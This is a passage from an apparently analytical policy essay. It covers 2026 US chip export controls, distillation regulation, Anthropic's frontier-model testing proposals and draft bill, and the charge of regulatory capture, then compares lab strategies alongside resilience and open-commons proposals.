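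| Mandatory testing | Transparency laws in several states; a voluntary White House accord | The FRONTIER Act in Congress; Anthropic's own draft |

Before chip policy tightened, the Trump administration loosened it in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

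Congress now seems likely to go further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main one would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). They would go into a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

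Distillation policy is much less advanced. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A bill from October would only have the government advise companies on how to resist distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

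On testing, Anthropic has had more success with the states. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require frontier developers to be more open about safety. Amodei thinks such laws are no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to airliners and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release. Congress has not gone that far, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

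### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Anthropic invites this suspicion because chip controls and action against distillation would both hinder cheap rivals such as Moonshot. In July some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal.

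The proposal for testing is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside Amodei's essay, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It also applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic and its largest rivals would therefore bear most of the burden and face fines tied to their global revenue.

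The revenue and research spending thresholds that exempt small companies also weaken the rule. Z.ai earns too little to be covered unless it spends $1 billion on research, even though its GLM-5.3 is the sort of model that needs testing. Amodei's July demand to test every sufficiently capable model would cover GLM-5.3, but it would also affect many smaller developers, whose models would need at least a quick test to find out how capable they are. Anthropic can't fully answer both the charge that it wants to burden small rivals and the worry that dangerous models will go untested.

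Critics got better evidence in October, when Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if it created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster. A disaster meant more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. In its own framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as that framework.

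Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said the company would change the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

A policy can help Anthropic and still reduce the risk, so Anthropic's motives don't show whether chip controls are a good idea. But Anthropic drafted a weaker law than it had publicly called for and offered to change it only after outsiders had read it, which is a good reason for somebody else to write the law.

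### Resilience and an open research commons

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from the expectation that highly capable models will stay widely available. They consider AI a transformative technology, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. The three now want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

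The logic is easiest to see if we write the expected harm from misuse as

harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Guarding a frontier model reduces the number of capable attempts at an attack until a follower releases a similar model. Resilience reduces the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does, whichever model the attacker uses, so it still helps after Z.ai catches up.

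Anthropic itself recommends many such measures. Its framework covers DNA screening and the slower defences against disease. The company also suggests strengthening the software that the internet runs on and replacing old systems in critical infrastructure. It admits that plans for dealing with AI systems that escape their developers' control are much less developed.

The problem is that defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers, especially in biology, where Amodei also expects attackers to have the advantage. Kapoor and colleagues argue that slow-moving institutions delay the benefits of AI. If so, they will also delay improvements in hospital security and outbreak detection, while a small criminal gang can adopt AI without a procurement process. Kapoor and colleagues do accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its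 own sake.

A lab can accept that powerful AI will spread and still try to keep its lead. Firefox's developers repaired so many flaws in April because Anthropic had a model that nobody else could offer them. A lab that left the frontier could still pay for air filters and software repairs, but it would have to guess which capability was coming next.

Others welcome diffusion because they fear concentrated power. Konwinski takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but thinks people have largely not examined the instinct to centralise AI in response. Under centralisation, a handful of companies would decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. Anthropic's policy on degrading answers, since reversed, worried Konwinski mainly because the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

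Amodei shares some of this worry, writing that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He favors regulation and internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Konwinski proposes an open research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, strong models and public and charitable funding. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

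A commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs, as Konwinski admits, so it would probably produce near-frontier models. Moonshot already gives such models away, but without the training data and the versions saved during training, which safety researchers need to study how a behaviour develops. A commons that published these would be useful even if its models were six months behind the frontier. If it did reach the frontier and published its weights, it would leave everyone less time to prepare, and nobody could take the weights back.

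### The plans under three conditions

How these plans compare depends on how far behind the followers are and whether AI-driven research lets one lab get further ahead of the others. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Plan | Followers 3 months behind | Followers 18 months behind | One lab pulls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a few months behind | Cheap research, but little to sell | Works well: the lab's models are still far better than free ones | Fails: a few months may hide the systems that matter most |
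| Work outside frontier labs | Strong: open models are good subjects | Weaker: more depends on access to closed models | Vital, but only for people the leader lets in |
| Lead and slow followers | Small gains at first, none over close rivals | Valuable if the leading labs agree to use the time | Valuable if the lab in front is careful, dangerous if not |
| Build resilience and a commons | Urgent, with little warning of each new threat | More time for slow defences; the commons is more useful | Helps against misuse, less against the leader's own AI |

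The first column, which is close to the present, favours resilience and work outside the labs, because both get most of their value from models that are already available or soon will be.

If free models trail the frontier by 18 months, staying behind the frontier becomes a serious business plan. A lab six months behind would still be a year ahead of any free model, so it could charge a premium without advancing the frontier. Such a lab would have as much reason as Anthropic to support chip controls. Eighteen months might also be long enough to develop a vaccine, though it is still a short time to refit the ventilation in a country's buildings.

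If one lab pulls far ahead, outsiders may no longer be able to learn much about its best models from the ones it releases. Outside evaluators would need to agree on access in advance, because a lab that far ahead would have little reason to grant it later. That lab might also not be the one that cares most about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within weeks of one another, so leading now gives Anthropic a good chance of being the one to pull far ahead, but no guarantee. A lab that had chosen to stay six months behind would have almost no chance.
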